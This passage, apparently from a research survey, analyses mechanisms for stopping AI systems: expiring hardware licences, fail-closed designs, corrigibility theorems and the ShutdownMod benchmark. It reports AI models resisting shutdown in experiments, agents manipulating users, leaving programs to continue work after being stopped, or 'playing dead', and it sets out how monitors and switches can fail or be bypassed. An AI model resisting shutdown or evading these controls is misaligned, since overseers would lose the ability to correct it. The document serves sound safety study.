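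Petrie chose this design because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to chips in unknown locations that are shielded and disconnected from the internet. This is a good argument for using expiring permissions against theft and smuggling, but a weaker one for using them in a developer's own data centre, where staff know where the chips are and can usually reach them.

Random numbers prevent an owner from reusing old licences, but they may not prevent stockpiling. Petrie's description sets no upper limit on a block's allowance, so an owner could presumably present one licence after another and build up a reserve inside the chip, unless the issuer rationed them. Switching the chip off would erase the reserve, because the allowance starts at zero whenever the power comes on. For the firmware version, Petrie suggests that before issuing new licences, regulators ask for signed evidence from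 the chip that it has used its old ones.

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, are more ambitious. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) introduces them in a series commissioned by ARIA, a British government research agency. A processor beside or inside the AI chip would check what the chip is doing against agreed rules, and a secure enclosure would protect it from tampering. The technical volume, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), lists control over the chip's use, accurate timekeeping and infrequent false positives among the design goals. The target is large-scale readiness by 2027, but the volume estimates that guarantees built into the chips themselves would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer starts work to when the new chips displace older ones in frontier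 development. Until then, developers could still use chips without the controls.

Progress has been slow. The forum post *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* reports about $4 million in funding and a successful demonstration of an early prototype in November 2024, but says flexHEGs are not ready for deployment and have no active projects. If that is still true, the 2027 target looks out of reach. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) say research on AI chip licensing is at an early stage. The closest deployed system they mention is Intel On Demand, which requires customers to buy licences for certain chip functions. None of these designs has the kind of formal proof that Tegmark and Omohundro had in mind. Petrie argues for the security of both designs by listing possible attacks and countermeasures.

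Politics may cause further delay. Nvidia has said it wants "no kill switches" in its chips. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, concerns the location of chips. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a page supporting the bill, claims that it prohibits kill switches, but the text it quotes states only that the bill does not require them. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, which criticises the bill, points out that the Department of Commerce would have to assess whether further mechanisms are needed, possibly including a kill switch. The Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (July 2026) reports that the bill might become part of the Senate's annual defence legislation.

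### The longest overrun

The overrun is how long an AI keeps running after the issuer decides to stop it. It is longest when the issuer signs a token just before that decision. The table gives the longest overrun for several kinds of permission.

| Permission | Longest overrun |
|---|---|
| One-hour token with a fixed expiry time | One hour plus clock error |
| 24 hoarded one-hour tokens that start counting on use | One day of running |
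| Licence for 10¹⁵ clock cycles | About 5.8 days at two billion cycles a second |
| Built-in expiry date 90 days after release | Up to 90 days |

The licence for 10¹⁵ cycles is the example in Petrie's firmware design, and the chip speed is a round figure for illustration. The allowance in a security block limits computation rather than elapsed time, so an owner could leave the chip idle for a month and use the remaining allowance afterwards. This may be acceptable if the danger is a huge training run, which needs a lot of computation, but it is less reassuring if an agent could do serious harm with an hour of computation at a time it chose.

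Even a one-hour token stops a system more slowly than a stop message that gets through. In the first section's illustration, the system stopped about 24 minutes after the danger began. If the staff can only withhold a token, the same danger may last 84 minutes. An installation can use both, so that the message stops the system quickly and the expiry limits the damage if the message is lost. For SoundGate, hourly permissions would limit the effect of a lost cancellation to about an hour.

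*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes licensing as a way to pause AI development across many countries, and calls it a "controllable pause button" for governments or international bodies. The pause would be complete only when the longest licence in circulation expired.

### The price in false stops

A chip that stops in silence also stops when the silence is an accident. Suppose a system needs a new token every hour and makes up to three attempts to get it. If each attempt fails 1% of the time and the failures are independent, all three fail with probability 0.01³, or one in a million. A year has 8,760 hours, so the chance of at least one false stop in a year is

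1 − (1 − 0.000001)⁸⁷⁶⁰ ≈ 0.0087

or about 0.9%. With a single attempt per token, the same system would suffer about 88 false stops a year, so the retries seem to solve the problem almost completely.

They do so only because of the independence assumption. In practice, if a broken router makes one attempt fail, another attempt ten minutes later will probably fail too. If each of the two retries fails half the time, the chance that all three attempts fail for a given token is 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5, or one in 400, which is about 22 false stops a year.

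A single long outage is enough to make the figure wrong. Suppose the renewal attempts come 30, 20 and 10 minutes before a token expires. A two-hour outage then covers all three attempts for at least one token, whenever it starts, so it always causes a false stop. Yet one such outage a year raises the average failure rate of the attempts by only about 0.02 percentage points. If many data centres depend on the same issuer, such an outage stops all of them within the same few hours.

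Better retries cannot remove the conflict between tolerating outages and stopping promptly, because the chip cannot tell an issuer who refuses to send a token from one whose connection has failed. After the issuer withholds renewal, the chip may therefore run for at least as long as the longest outage it is meant to survive. If it must keep running through every outage of up to two days, it must also keep running for two days after renewal is withheld.

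A false stop can also be permanent. Petrie notes that an attacker who destroyed every copy of the signing keys would disable the chips for good, and recommends storing encrypted backups in several places.

### Longer tokens and automatic renewal

Users who lose work when a network failure blocks renewal will want longer-lasting tokens, and the published designs already move in that direction. Petrie recommends licences that last for days so that they outlast network failures, with satellite links or physically transported storage devices as emergency channels. The firmware design would ideally store several licences on the chip to avoid interruptions. It may also need large allowances per licence, because the secure memory that records used licences may have only tens or hundreds of free bits, which limits how many licences the chip can accept in its lifetime. O'Gara and colleagues leave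 the right size as an open question, since smaller limits mean more frequent renewals.

Automating renewals can also reduce false stops and paperwork. Petrie suggests that a regulator's key could immediately sign requests for chips the regulator has approved in advance. Automation may be unavoidable when tokens expire quickly, because an issuer who reviewed hourly tokens by hand would face 8,760 decisions a year for each system, nearly all of them routine.

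But if a server renews every approved chip automatically, the operator's silence no longer stops the AI, which keeps running until someone notices the danger and tells the server to stop renewing. That instruction is a stop signal, so the first section's points about operator availability apply to it. Expiring permissions still help, because the signal goes to a server the issuer controls rather than to a chip that may be out of reach, and the AI can't keep itself running by cutting its own network connection.

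A compromise is to renew the permission only on evidence of compliance. Petrie and Aarne mention licences that depend on auditors receiving evidence that the chip's use met the agreed guarantees. If the evidence does not arrive, the permission lapses. This restores the safe default but causes more false stops when the reporting breaks down, and it works only if the AI cannot fake the evidence.

### Train control as a verified comparison

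Railways have long used expiring permissions, although theirs usually end at a place rather than a time. In the European Train Control System, a trackside computer called a radio block centre grants each train a movement authority, which allows it to travel up to a certain point. The train must brake before that point unless the centre extends the authority. If the radio fails, no extension arrives and the train stops.

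Platzer and Quesel (2009), in *European Train Control System*, proved with a computer tool called KeYmaera that a model of this arrangement is safe. Their logic handles both the controller's decisions and the continuous motion of the train. The controller checks the remaining distance at intervals of at most ε seconds and brakes if that distance falls below a safety margin. For a train that must come to a complete halt, the margin has to be at least

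v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv)

where v is the speed, b the braking deceleration and A the greatest acceleration. The first term is the braking distance. The rest covers the distance the train travels before the next check and the extra braking distance it needs because it may have sped up in the meantime. For a train at 50 metres per second (180 km/h), with b = 1, A = 0.5 and ε = 1, the braking distance is 1,250 metres and the whole margin about 1,325 metres.

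The proof assumes that the brakes deliver the deceleration b, that the controller knows the train's position and speed, and that it runs its check on time. It also requires that the radio block centre never pull an authority back so abruptly that a moving train cannot comply. To rule out collisions, the centre must grant authority only over track that is clear of other trains. Platzer and Quesel extended the result to bounded disturbances in the train's motion. They also proved a liveness property, that a train can reach any point on the line, provided the centre keeps granting the necessary authorities.

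This shows that people can verify that a permission expires safely, even when it governs a heavy physical object. But the railway has advantages. Its centre extends an authority because equipment shows that the track ahead is free, and nobody has comparably reliable equipment for detecting that an AI has become dangerous. A train also doesn't try to obtain more authority than it should have. And a stationary train is usually safe, so the railway can tolerate many false stops to prevent one collision.

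### Dickson's objections and the reply

Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, doubts that proofs can establish much about the physical world. He argues that a proof concerns a simplified model, and that applying it to reality would require detailed data about the starting conditions. For example, he says engineers could guarantee properties of the Perseverance Mars lander's onboard software, but could not rule out a failed landing or a software failure caused by a defective transistor. He also expects any guarantees about the world to hold for short periods at best.

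The published reply, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, defends the scheme of Dalrymple and colleagues. It accepts that a guarantee is always relative to a model, but argues that the model need not be exact. Engineers can use a sound overapproximation, a model that allows for everything the real system might do and possibly more. For example, a model may correctly state that a temperature stays below 50 degrees without an exact figure or full knowledge of the starting conditions. For cases the model fails to cover, the reply relies on the monitoring that Dalrymple and colleagues recommend.

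The train proof similarly needs only a lower limit on braking, not the exact condition of the brakes. A proof for a token-fed chip could treat the clock the same way. If the clock never runs slower than 99.9% of the true rate, a one-hour token lasts at most about 3.6 seconds too long. Dickson's defective transistor is still a fair objection, since a fault that froze the clock would break this assumption. Redundancy helps with such faults. Petrie suggests comparing several meters of chip use and discarding the remaining allowance if they disagree, so a fault that might have caused a missed stop causes a false stop instead.

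The reply quotes the original proposal that developers deploy an AI for a limited time, then shut it down or move it to a safe mode unless they have verified it again by the end. The AI's permission to run therefore expires, and renewing it requires a proof. A shorter period makes each verification easier but leaves less time to complete it, and the reply describes the right period as an open question. It also acknowledges that today's verified systems take a lot of labour to build and are simpler than the ones the scheme would need to cover. It expresses hope that AI tools will soon make the modelling much easier.

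The reply is convincing about brakes and about clocks that no one has tampered with, because engineers can measure a limit and add a margin. It is less convincing about the issuer, who raises the same problem as the operator in the first section, because a model that allows every behaviour includes an issuer who renews every token forever. A monitor would not help much, because a dangerous AI and a harmless one may produce the same orderly series of renewals.

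### Work that starts when the agent stops

Expiring permissions stop an AI when renewal signals cease, but a missing signal may also cause other software to start. For example, a program in *Safe AI Evaluation* begins a task when an agent's regular signal ceases. Such programs have ordinary uses, such as starting a backup service when the main one fails, but an agent might also set one up to continue its own work after a shutdown.

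The remedy in *Safe AI Evaluation* depends on the order of events. A shutdown controller records the tasks each agent has started or scheduled, and it must disable the waiting task before it stops the agent. If a service has to continue, a trusted replacement must take over first. An issuer who decides to withhold renewal can follow this order because the current token leaves some time to prepare, so a longer overrun is useful in this one respect.

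An accidental lapse gives no such warning. If the connection to the issuer fails overnight, the chip halts when its token expires, the agent's signal stops, and the waiting program starts before anyone has looked at the records. The program could not run on hardware that depended on the same expired tokens. But waiting for a signal takes very little computing power, so an agent with network access could leave the program on an ordinary server that needs no tokens.

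## Corrigibility theorems that assume a watchful human

Gates and expiring permissions restrain an AI from outside, whatever it is trying to do. Research on corrigibility concerns the AI's own choices. A corrigible agent accepts correction and shutdown, so it would not leave a program behind to carry on its work. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) quotes a definition from Soares and colleagues (2015). Under this definition, a corrigible agent tolerates or assists attempts to alter it or turn it off. It doesn't try to manipulate or deceive its programmers. It tends to repair a broken safety measure, such as a shutdown button, or at least reports the fault. It also preserves the programmers' ability to shut it down, even when it creates new agents.

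All of this describes the agent. Several researchers have formalized parts of it as theorems, and many of their results also depend on assumptions about the person operating the switch.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study a robot that is considering an action without knowing how much a human would value it. Call that value U, which may be negative. The robot can act at once and bypass the human, for example by disabling the off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can wait, and the human then either lets the action go ahead or switches the robot off. The robot wants whatever is best for the human, so it compares expected values, written E:

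- act: E[U]
- switch off: 0
- wait: E[max(U, 0)]

The last line assumes that the human knows U and allows the action only when U is positive. The expression max(U, 0) means the larger of U and 0. It is never less than U and never less than 0, so its average can't be less than either alternative. Waiting is therefore at least as good as acting or switching off. Its advantage over acting is

E[max(U, 0)] − E[U] = E[max(−U, 0)]

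which is the harm the robot expects the human to prevent. If the robot is certain that U is positive, the advantage is zero and the robot has no reason to prefer waiting. This is why *The Off-Switch Game* names the robot's uncertainty about what the human wants as one of its two key assumptions. The other is a "somewhat rational" human.

The value of waiting for the human depends on how well the human judges. Suppose, as a made-up example, that U is +1 with probability 0.7 and −2 with probability 0.3. Acting is worth 0.1, and waiting for a perfect judge is worth 0.7. If the human judges correctly with probability q, waiting is worth 1.3q − 0.6, which is more than 0.1 only when q is above about 0.54. Below that, the robot would serve the human better by disabling the switch.

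Later papers refined this part of the model. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out the robot's choice for any beliefs and any degree of human irrationality, and shows that the choice depends on just five statistics. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, object that the 2017 analysis unrealistically models an irrational human as someone who minimises their own utility. They instead model a human who reasons well, subject to cognitive limits. They prove that a robot always stays under the supervision of a fully rational human, but that to stay under the supervision of a human with limited rationality, it must explicitly model its own uncertainty about what the human values.

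### An absent human

In these versions of the game, the human always answers. The following example, invented for illustration, removes that assumption. The human is at the console with probability r and judges perfectly when there. Otherwise nobody answers, and silence lets the action proceed. With the same U as before, waiting is worth

0.7r + 0.1(1 − r) = 0.1 + 0.6r

and the chance of harm is 0.3(1 − r).

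| Chance that the human is present | Value of waiting | Value of acting | Chance of harm after waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0% |
| 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.10 | 3% |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 15% |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 30% |

Waiting is never worth less than acting, so the robot never has a reason to avoid the human. This result holds even when r is 0, but harmful actions then go ahead as often as they would without a switch.

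The robot may also draw the wrong conclusion from silence. If nobody stops it and it believes that r is 0.9, it should put the chance of harm at 0.03/0.73, or about 4%. But if the console is always empty, the chance is still 30%.

The obvious fix is a fail-closed rule, which blocks the action if the human is silent. Waiting then leads to no harm and is worth 0.7r. At r = 0.9 this is 0.63, only slightly less than the 0.64 without the rule. But if r falls below one in seven, waiting is worth less than acting, and the robot has a reason to bypass the switch. A fail-closed rule therefore needs either a human who is present reasonably often or a barrier that the robot can't get around. SoundGate is such a barrier, as long as every consequential action passes through it.

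### Shutdown instructability

Carey and Everitt make the human's part an explicit condition. In their model, the agent first does something that may influence the human. The human then either requests shutdown or doesn't, the agent decides whether to obey, and the system, including any agents it has created, either shuts down or keeps running. Their running example is a chatbot trained to maximise the time a person spends talking to it. The chatbot might steer the conversation so that the person never asks it to stop, or it might open a new chat window after the person does.

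Write H = 0 for a shutdown request, S = 0 for a completed shutdown, U for the human's utility, and U₀ for the utility the human would get if the system shut down. An agent is "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions:

- **Obedience:** P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. If someone requested shutdown, the system would certainly shut down. The "do" marks a hypothetical intervention, so the condition also covers situations in which the human would not in fact have asked.
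- **Vigilance:** the human requests shutdown whenever E[U | information] < E[U₀ | information], in other words whenever the human's information implies that stopping is better than continuing. The agent must ensure that this happens with probability 1.
- **Caution:** E[U₀] ≥ 0. Shutting the system down does no harm on average.

Their Proposition 6 states that such an agent is beneficial, meaning that E[U] is at least 0. The proof divides situations by what the human can see. Where stopping looks better, a vigilant human requests shutdown and an obedient agent complies, so the human gets exactly the shutdown utility. Everywhere else, continuing is at least as good as stopping. The human's expected utility is therefore at least as high as under shutdown, and caution ensures that the expected utility under shutdown is at least 0.

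Unlike obedience and caution, which describe the agent's conduct, vigilance describes the human's, although the agent can undermine it. In assume-guarantee terms, vigilance is an assumption about the environment that the component, here the agent, must also help keep true. It concerns only missed stops, so a human who constantly requests shutdown still counts as perfectly vigilant.

Carey and Everitt acknowledge that the approach needs constant supervision, which may be impractical, but they defend requiring probability 1. Their Theorem 14 concerns a human whose preferences change, along with the requests that follow from them. Provided the change doesn't weaken vigilance, this human is guaranteed never to do worse than under shutdown if and only if obedience and vigilance both hold. A single lapse leaves some case in which the human does worse by failing to control the agent.

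### Deception and withheld information

Vigilance and caution each rule out one way an agent could benefit from its influence on the human, and obedience alone rules out neither. Vigilance fails if a false report persuades someone not to stop the agent when stopping it would be better. It fails even if the person sincerely believed the report, because the expectation in the definition uses the agent's real policy. An agent might instead make itself indispensable, so that shutting it down would be a disaster. A vigilant person may then let it run, but caution fails.

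Other kinds of manipulation remain possible. Carey and Everitt describe an agent that cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. The human is still better off overall, so vigilance doesn't require a shutdown request.

They also write that an agent meeting their conditions can't avoid shutdown by withholding information. This seems too strong. Suppose the agent in the earlier example, whose action is worth either +1 or −2, hides everything that would show which value applies. Given what the person can see, continuing is worth 0.1 on average and stopping is worth 0, so a person who never requests shutdown counts as vigilant. If the agent would obey a request and shutdown is harmless, all three conditions hold. Yet the action causes harm 30% of the time, and a well-informed person would have prevented all of it. Proposition 6 still holds because the average utility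 is 0.1.

Of the four links in the stop-signal channel, vigilance therefore covers the decision but not detection. For the same reason, an absent human who sees nothing can count as vigilant. The condition would require a human who sees nothing to stop the agent only if the odds were worse. With a 0.5 probability of harm, for example, continuing would be worth −0.5.

### An agent that works out when to stop

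An agent might shut down when necessary without waiting for a request. Carey and Everitt call it "shutdown aligned" if it does so in every case where a vigilant human would have to ask. They examine cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a method in which the agent tries to maximise the human's utility while learning from the human's behaviour what that utility is. Their Proposition 18 states that such an agent is shutdown aligned under four conditions:

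1. The agent knows the human's values from its observations.
2. The agent's decision determines whether the system shuts down.
3. The human doesn't request shutdown when it isn't needed.
4. The agent knows everything the human has observed.

Only condition 3 restricts the human's behaviour. It rules out false stop requests but doesn't require anyone to send a necessary one, which makes the result attractive for cases where nobody is at the console. But conditions 1 and 4 require a great deal of knowledge, and none of the four prevents the agent from misleading people. Carey and Everitt give the example of a chatbot that manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what the user requests. It is shutdown aligned because it has worked out what the user really wants. If it were wrong about that, the user would have no working stop signal to correct it.

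Other methods try to remove the agent's incentive to influence the shutdown request. Utility indifference, for instance, gives the agent a compensating reward when someone requests shutdown. The theorems about these methods assume that the human will stay vigilant if the agent lacks this incentive. Carey and Everitt call this a "bridging assumption". It is a large assumption, because an agent with no incentive to influence the human may also have no reason to tell the human anything.

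They propose an algorithm that pursues a task with obedience, vigilance and caution as constraints. Applying it directly would require the human's true utility function, because vigilance and caution both refer to it. They admit that anyone who had that function would have much less need for shutdown requests. They hope that methods such as debates between AI advisers, or tools that detect lying, might bring real systems close enough to vigilance.

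### Nayebi's five scores

The human in the original off-switch game knows U. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the state of the world may be hidden from both sides, and the human and the AI each receive their own observations, so the human may stop a useful action or permit a harmful one even when reasoning well. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, reports this work's finding that giving the human more information, or the AI less, can weaken the AI's incentive to wait, because the choice to wait itself conveys information.

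Nayebi avoids the problem by rewarding the agent for waiting, whatever comes of it. The agent maximises a weighted sum of five scores, with weights α₁ to α₅ in decreasing order:

1. Deference: +1 for waiting, −1 for acting alone or switching itself off.
2. Access to the switch: a penalty for changing the chance that the switch works.
3. Truthfulness: +1 if everything the agent says is true, −1 otherwise.
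4. Low impact: a penalty of up to 1 for moves that change what is possible later.
5. Usefulness: the value of the task, between −B and B.

The weights must satisfy three inequalities. The one that secures deference is

α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅

Doubling both sides of the condition shows where it comes from. Waiting instead of acting gains 2α₁, while acting can gain at most 2α₃ + α₄ + 2Bα₅ from truthfulness, impact and usefulness combined. Acting can't gain on the second score, because waiting leaves the switch as it was. In the running example B is 2, and in the simplest case weights of 11, 8, 6, 5 and 1 satisfy the condition, because waiting gains 22 and acting can gain at most 21.

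According to Theorem 1, the agent's best policy in a single round under these inequalities is to wait whenever it can, leave the switch working, tell the truth and keep its impact low, and to pursue the task within those limits. This holds however badly the human judges, because the deference score doesn't depend on the human's reply. This improves on the original game, in which a human with poor judgment gives the robot a reason to disable the switch.

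A corrigible agent can still do harm, though. Nayebi proves that an agent can be corrigible without being net beneficial, and the reverse. Proposition 3 guarantees benefit by adding vigilance and caution as assumptions and applying Carey and Everitt's Proposition 6, so the guarantee about outcomes again depends on a watchful human.

The game also requires the human to reply "on" or "off" after the agent waits, so it doesn't cover silence. A developer who treated silence as "on" could build an agent that satisfied Theorem 1 perfectly but did harm 30% of the time when no one was at the console.

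In a workshop version published in 2026, Nayebi considers a human who already cannot reach the switch. The agent then incurs no impact penalty, because its own move has changed nothing. But the same version penalises any move that raises or lowers the chance of someone pressing the button. Read literally, this would penalise the agent for repairing a broken link to the console or calling back an absent operator. Soares and colleagues wanted an agent to repair or report such faults, but Nayebi's list of criteria omits this. Penalising only moves that lower the chance would help, but the agent might then encourage people to shut it down, which Nayebi also wants to prevent.

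### From one round to many

Theorem 3 extends the result to agents that work over many rounds, create other agents and have learned their five scores imperfectly. It gives an upper bound on the probability that the agent ever acts without approval, lies or takes an irreversible step. Its net benefit result again assumes vigilance and caution, but vigilance now means that the task has a non-negative expected value in every round where the agent behaves safely.

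The conditions stated in the 2025 version are much more restrictive than the summary suggests. They can be met only if the discount factor γ, the weight the agent gives to a reward one round later, is below 1/9. Designers of agents that plan ahead usually choose a value close to 1. The limit comes from the safety margins, the amounts by which a more important score outweighs the less important ones. Each margin must exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where M is the largest total score possible in a round. The margin for the impact score is less than α₄, and M is more than 4α₄, so α₄ must exceed 8α₄γ/(1 − γ), which requires γ < 1/9.

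The bound also multiplies the agent's learning and planning errors by the sum 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + …, with one term for each round. For ten rounds and any γ below 1/9, that sum is more than 400 million. Nayebi does not give these figures, but they follow from the definitions. Theorem 2, the matching bound for a single round, is far more useful. With the illustrative weights above and a combined error of 0.01, it limits the probability of failure to less than about 2.4%. The guarantee is therefore much stronger for one deferred decision than for a day of autonomous work.

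All this assumes that the agent still has its five scores. If an attacker may have replaced them, someone would have to inspect the agent. Nayebi's Proposition 4 states that no algorithm can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. The proof uses an agent that runs an arbitrary program and misbehaves only if the program finishes. An algorithm that could decide this for every such agent could also tell whether any given program finishes. This is the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve.

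The result means that no universal inspection can relieve the operator of the need to watch, although it is still possible to verify a particular system built with verification in mind, as Khan did with SoundGate's logic. Nayebi offers a partial solution in Proposition 5, under which a check limited to a fixed number of steps is feasible with randomised computation. If the check works by sampling runs, it could easily miss a failure that happens once in a billion runs, so it is safer to treat its result as a statistical limit. Such a check would work well with a permission that expires after the number of steps the check has covered.

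### An AI that presses its own button

Vincent Conitzer's *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, mentioned in the first section, argues that an AI that lets people turn it off is safe only if they recognize when it should be off and then turn it off. They may find the AI hard to assess, or they may not want to give up its benefits. In Conitzer's design, shutdown is the AI's primary goal, so the AI sends the stop signal itself when it can and does its ordinary task when it can't.

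The designers make the inner sandbox weak on purpose, so that any worrying capability opens it, and surround both it and the button with a much stronger outer sandbox. For example, they might set up a public website that opens the inner sandbox after a single visit. An AI that gained unrestricted access to the web could then shut itself down immediately. To cover manipulation, they could let the AI open the inner sandbox by solving puzzles about what other people believe, which should be easier than manipulating the staff.

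Conitzer describes an AI by a list of its capability levels, called a capabilities vector. Assumption 1 says that for every dangerous vector c there is a lower vector a such that:

- **1(a):** a, and anything above it, is enough to break out of the inner sandbox.
- **1(b):** developers will at some point try an AI with a vector b between a and c, and will finish evaluating it before they try stronger ones.
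- **1(c):** that AI will immediately break out and press the button.
- **1(d):** the developers will then immediately stop creating stronger AI.

Informal Theorem 1 is that the humans will never create an AI with a dangerous vector. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose they did create one. They would first have tried a weaker AI that was able to break out. That AI would have pressed the button, and the humans would have stopped before building the dangerous one.

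Suppose systems are rated from 1 to 10, danger begins at level 8, and the inner sandbox opens at level 5. The developers test a level-6 system, which presses the button, and they stop there. If they had jumped from level 4 to level 9, they would have had no warning, so 1(b) would fail. If they respond to the level-6 shutdown by strengthening the inner sandbox and moving on to levels 7 and 8, 1(d) fails, although to the team this may feel like fixing a bug. Conitzer fears that competing developers will do this repeatedly to get useful work out of the AI.

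The assumption is now that someone will halt development after the AI shuts down, rather than that someone will notice the danger and send a signal in time. This is better because the AI is off while people deliberate, so a decision that takes three weeks does no harm if nobody builds anything stronger in the meantime. But the decision may be harder to make, because a shutdown shows only that the AI opened the sandbox, and anyone with a deadline can argue that the capability it used was harmless.

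The remaining assumptions are demanding too. Under 1(a), the designers must anticipate every dangerous capability, and 1(c) assumes that training gives the AI exactly the goal they intended. Conitzer says that the assumptions are strong and that the theorem is meant to expose them. The design could also cause a very damaging false stop if society came to depend on an AI that later reached the button.

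### Whether agents would resist at all

Much of this work responds to the worry that capable agents will resist shutdown. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the leading arguments for this worry need substantial further assumptions to support fears of existential catastrophe (human extinction or something comparably permanent).

One of these arguments is that almost any goal is easier to achieve if the agent keeps running. Thorstad replies that an agent may have many goals, including human welfare, and that a catastrophe would defeat some of them. The argument therefore needs premises about what the agent's goals are and how it weighs them. Another argument is based on experiments in which Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and announced partway through that requesting the next one would trigger a shutdown. Three models, o3,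 GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. A prompt telling them to comply reduced the rates to 2%, 0% and 72% respectively. Thorstad points out that nothing serious was at stake, and that other researchers eliminated the resistance in three leading models by stating more clearly how to shut down.

Thorstad also examines two theorems. One, by Thornley, shows under six assumptions that an agent that prefers what happens when its shutdown button stays unpressed will try to prevent the button from being pressed. Thorstad objects that a request can change what the agent prefers. For example, a dog may prefer to eat something disgusting, but prefer to drop it once its owner tells it to. Benavoli and colleagues reach a similar position with a different argument. They recover Thornley's result when the preference about shutdown is independent of the task, and avoid it by letting that preference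 depend on the human's instruction and giving the instruction absolute priority. They add that such a preference is hard to learn from data, which partly answers Thorstad, since a dog's owner can rely on years of training.

The other theorem, by Krakovna and Kramar, assumes that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that fits its training. Thorstad objects that this leaves the agent with no guidance in new situations, so that a model that had learned not to steal garden snakes might well steal an albino one. The criticism is fair, but generalisation can also fail in less absurd ways. *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) proves, for two classes of agent, that an agent that accepts shutdown in one setting will largely do so in a sufficiently similar setting. The paper also describes an exception, in which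 a tiny change creates a state that closely resembles shutdown but that the agent can escape. An agent may then "play dead" in the new setting after passing every test in the old one.

Acting on mistaken fears also reduces performance, a loss Thorstad calls a safety tax. Cullen and colleagues trained agents to be indifferent to how long they run, so that they would have no reason to resist shutdown. In a small grid game where pressing a button extends play from two steps to five, an ordinary agent learns to press it and collect more coins. A fully indifferent agent presses it only half the time, however many coins the longer game offers.

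Thorstad makes a good case that the theorems don't establish a danger of extinction. But an agent that would never risk extinction might still resist shutdown while leaking medical records, and an operator would want to stop that too. Thorstad's version of the problem also concerns what agents do when someone requests shutdown and whether they try to prevent the request. It doesn't cover whether anyone recognises the danger and makes the request.

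One of Thorstad's own arguments is that an agent that cares about outcomes should obey a shutdown request because the request is evidence that something is badly wrong. How strong this evidence is depends on how well the operator judges. Suppose, for illustration, that one case in 10,000 is dangerous and that the operator requests shutdown in 90% of dangerous cases and 1% of harmless ones. A request then raises the chance of danger from 0.01% to about 0.9%. If the operator instead requests shutdown in 10% of harmless cases, the chance rises to only about 0.09%, and an agent that obeyed purely on the evidence would have far less reason to stop.

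## ShutdownMod: testing whether agents accept genuine stop requests and refuse forged ones

An operator's decision to stop an agent has no effect until something accepts the signal. Channel integrity makes two demands at this point: a genuine request must lead to a halt, and a forged one must not. As formulas, these are

□ ( sent ⇒ ◇≤T halted )

□ ( halted ⇒ sent )

"Sent" becomes true when an authorised operator sends a stop request and stays true afterwards. T includes time for both delivering the request and halting. The lower formula does not apply to runs that end because the task is finished. An agent can easily satisfy either formula alone, the upper one by stopping at any mention of stopping and the lower one by never stopping.

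Accepting genuine stop requests while refusing forged ones is hard for an agent that reads them as text, because strangers may have written some of what it reads. If a forged request has the same words in the same place as a genuine one, the model receives identical input and stops with the same probability p in both cases. It then misses a share 1 − p of genuine requests and obeys a share p of forged ones, so reducing either error rate raises the other by the same amount. To do better, the agent needs evidence that a forger can't copy, such as a digital signature.

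### A stop request inserted into recorded work

*ShutdownMod* measures how agents respond to stop requests in the middle of a job. The researchers used 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, and 50 from Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line work. They added 50 sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of developers' real conversations with coding agents. They cut off each task or session's recorded history of messages, commands and results at some point and inserted a stop request. They then gave this history to a model, which had to respond as if it had done the earlier work itself.

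One of the six requests was a bare instruction to stop. The other five gave a reason, which was an emergency halt by a human overseer, a production failure, a scheduled shutdown, a cancelled task or a nearly exhausted token budget (a limit on how much text the model may process). The researchers tested each request at ten positions in each of the 150 histories, with seven models from seven developers, for a total of 63,000 tests (7 × 150 × 6 × 10).

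The agent could terminate, defer, reject the request, or ask for a signature check. Its instructions included a fingerprint, a short code that identifies the trusted operator's key. A controller outside the agent's workspace signed the request text together with the task ID and the time. If the agent asked for a check, the controller reported whether the signature was valid, and the agent then had to choose. The check was optional, and an agent that terminated without it still counted as stopping.

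A response counted as non-compliant if the agent deferred, rejected the request or tried to continue the task. The researchers blocked all task commands from running. "Terminate" was only a reply, so it did not show that a real process would have ended and stayed off.

### How often agents failed to stop

Agents failed to comply with 3.6% of the requests on Terminal-Bench 2, 1.4% on SWE-chat and 0.8% on SWE-bench Verified. Three models accounted for most of these failures. On Terminal-Bench 2, the failure rate was 11.7% for Qwen 3.8 27B, 8.5% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.9% for Kimi K3, but at most 1.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.6, GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5.

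These rates leave out replies that neither stopped nor attempted any work, such as empty or garbled ones. Such replies made up another 6.0%, 1.9% and 2.4% of responses in the same three settings. They shouldn't all be called resistance, because an agent that meant to stop but garbled its reply would fall in this group. But none of them would have given an operator confirmation of a stop. On Terminal-Bench 2, only 90.3% of requests produced a valid stop.

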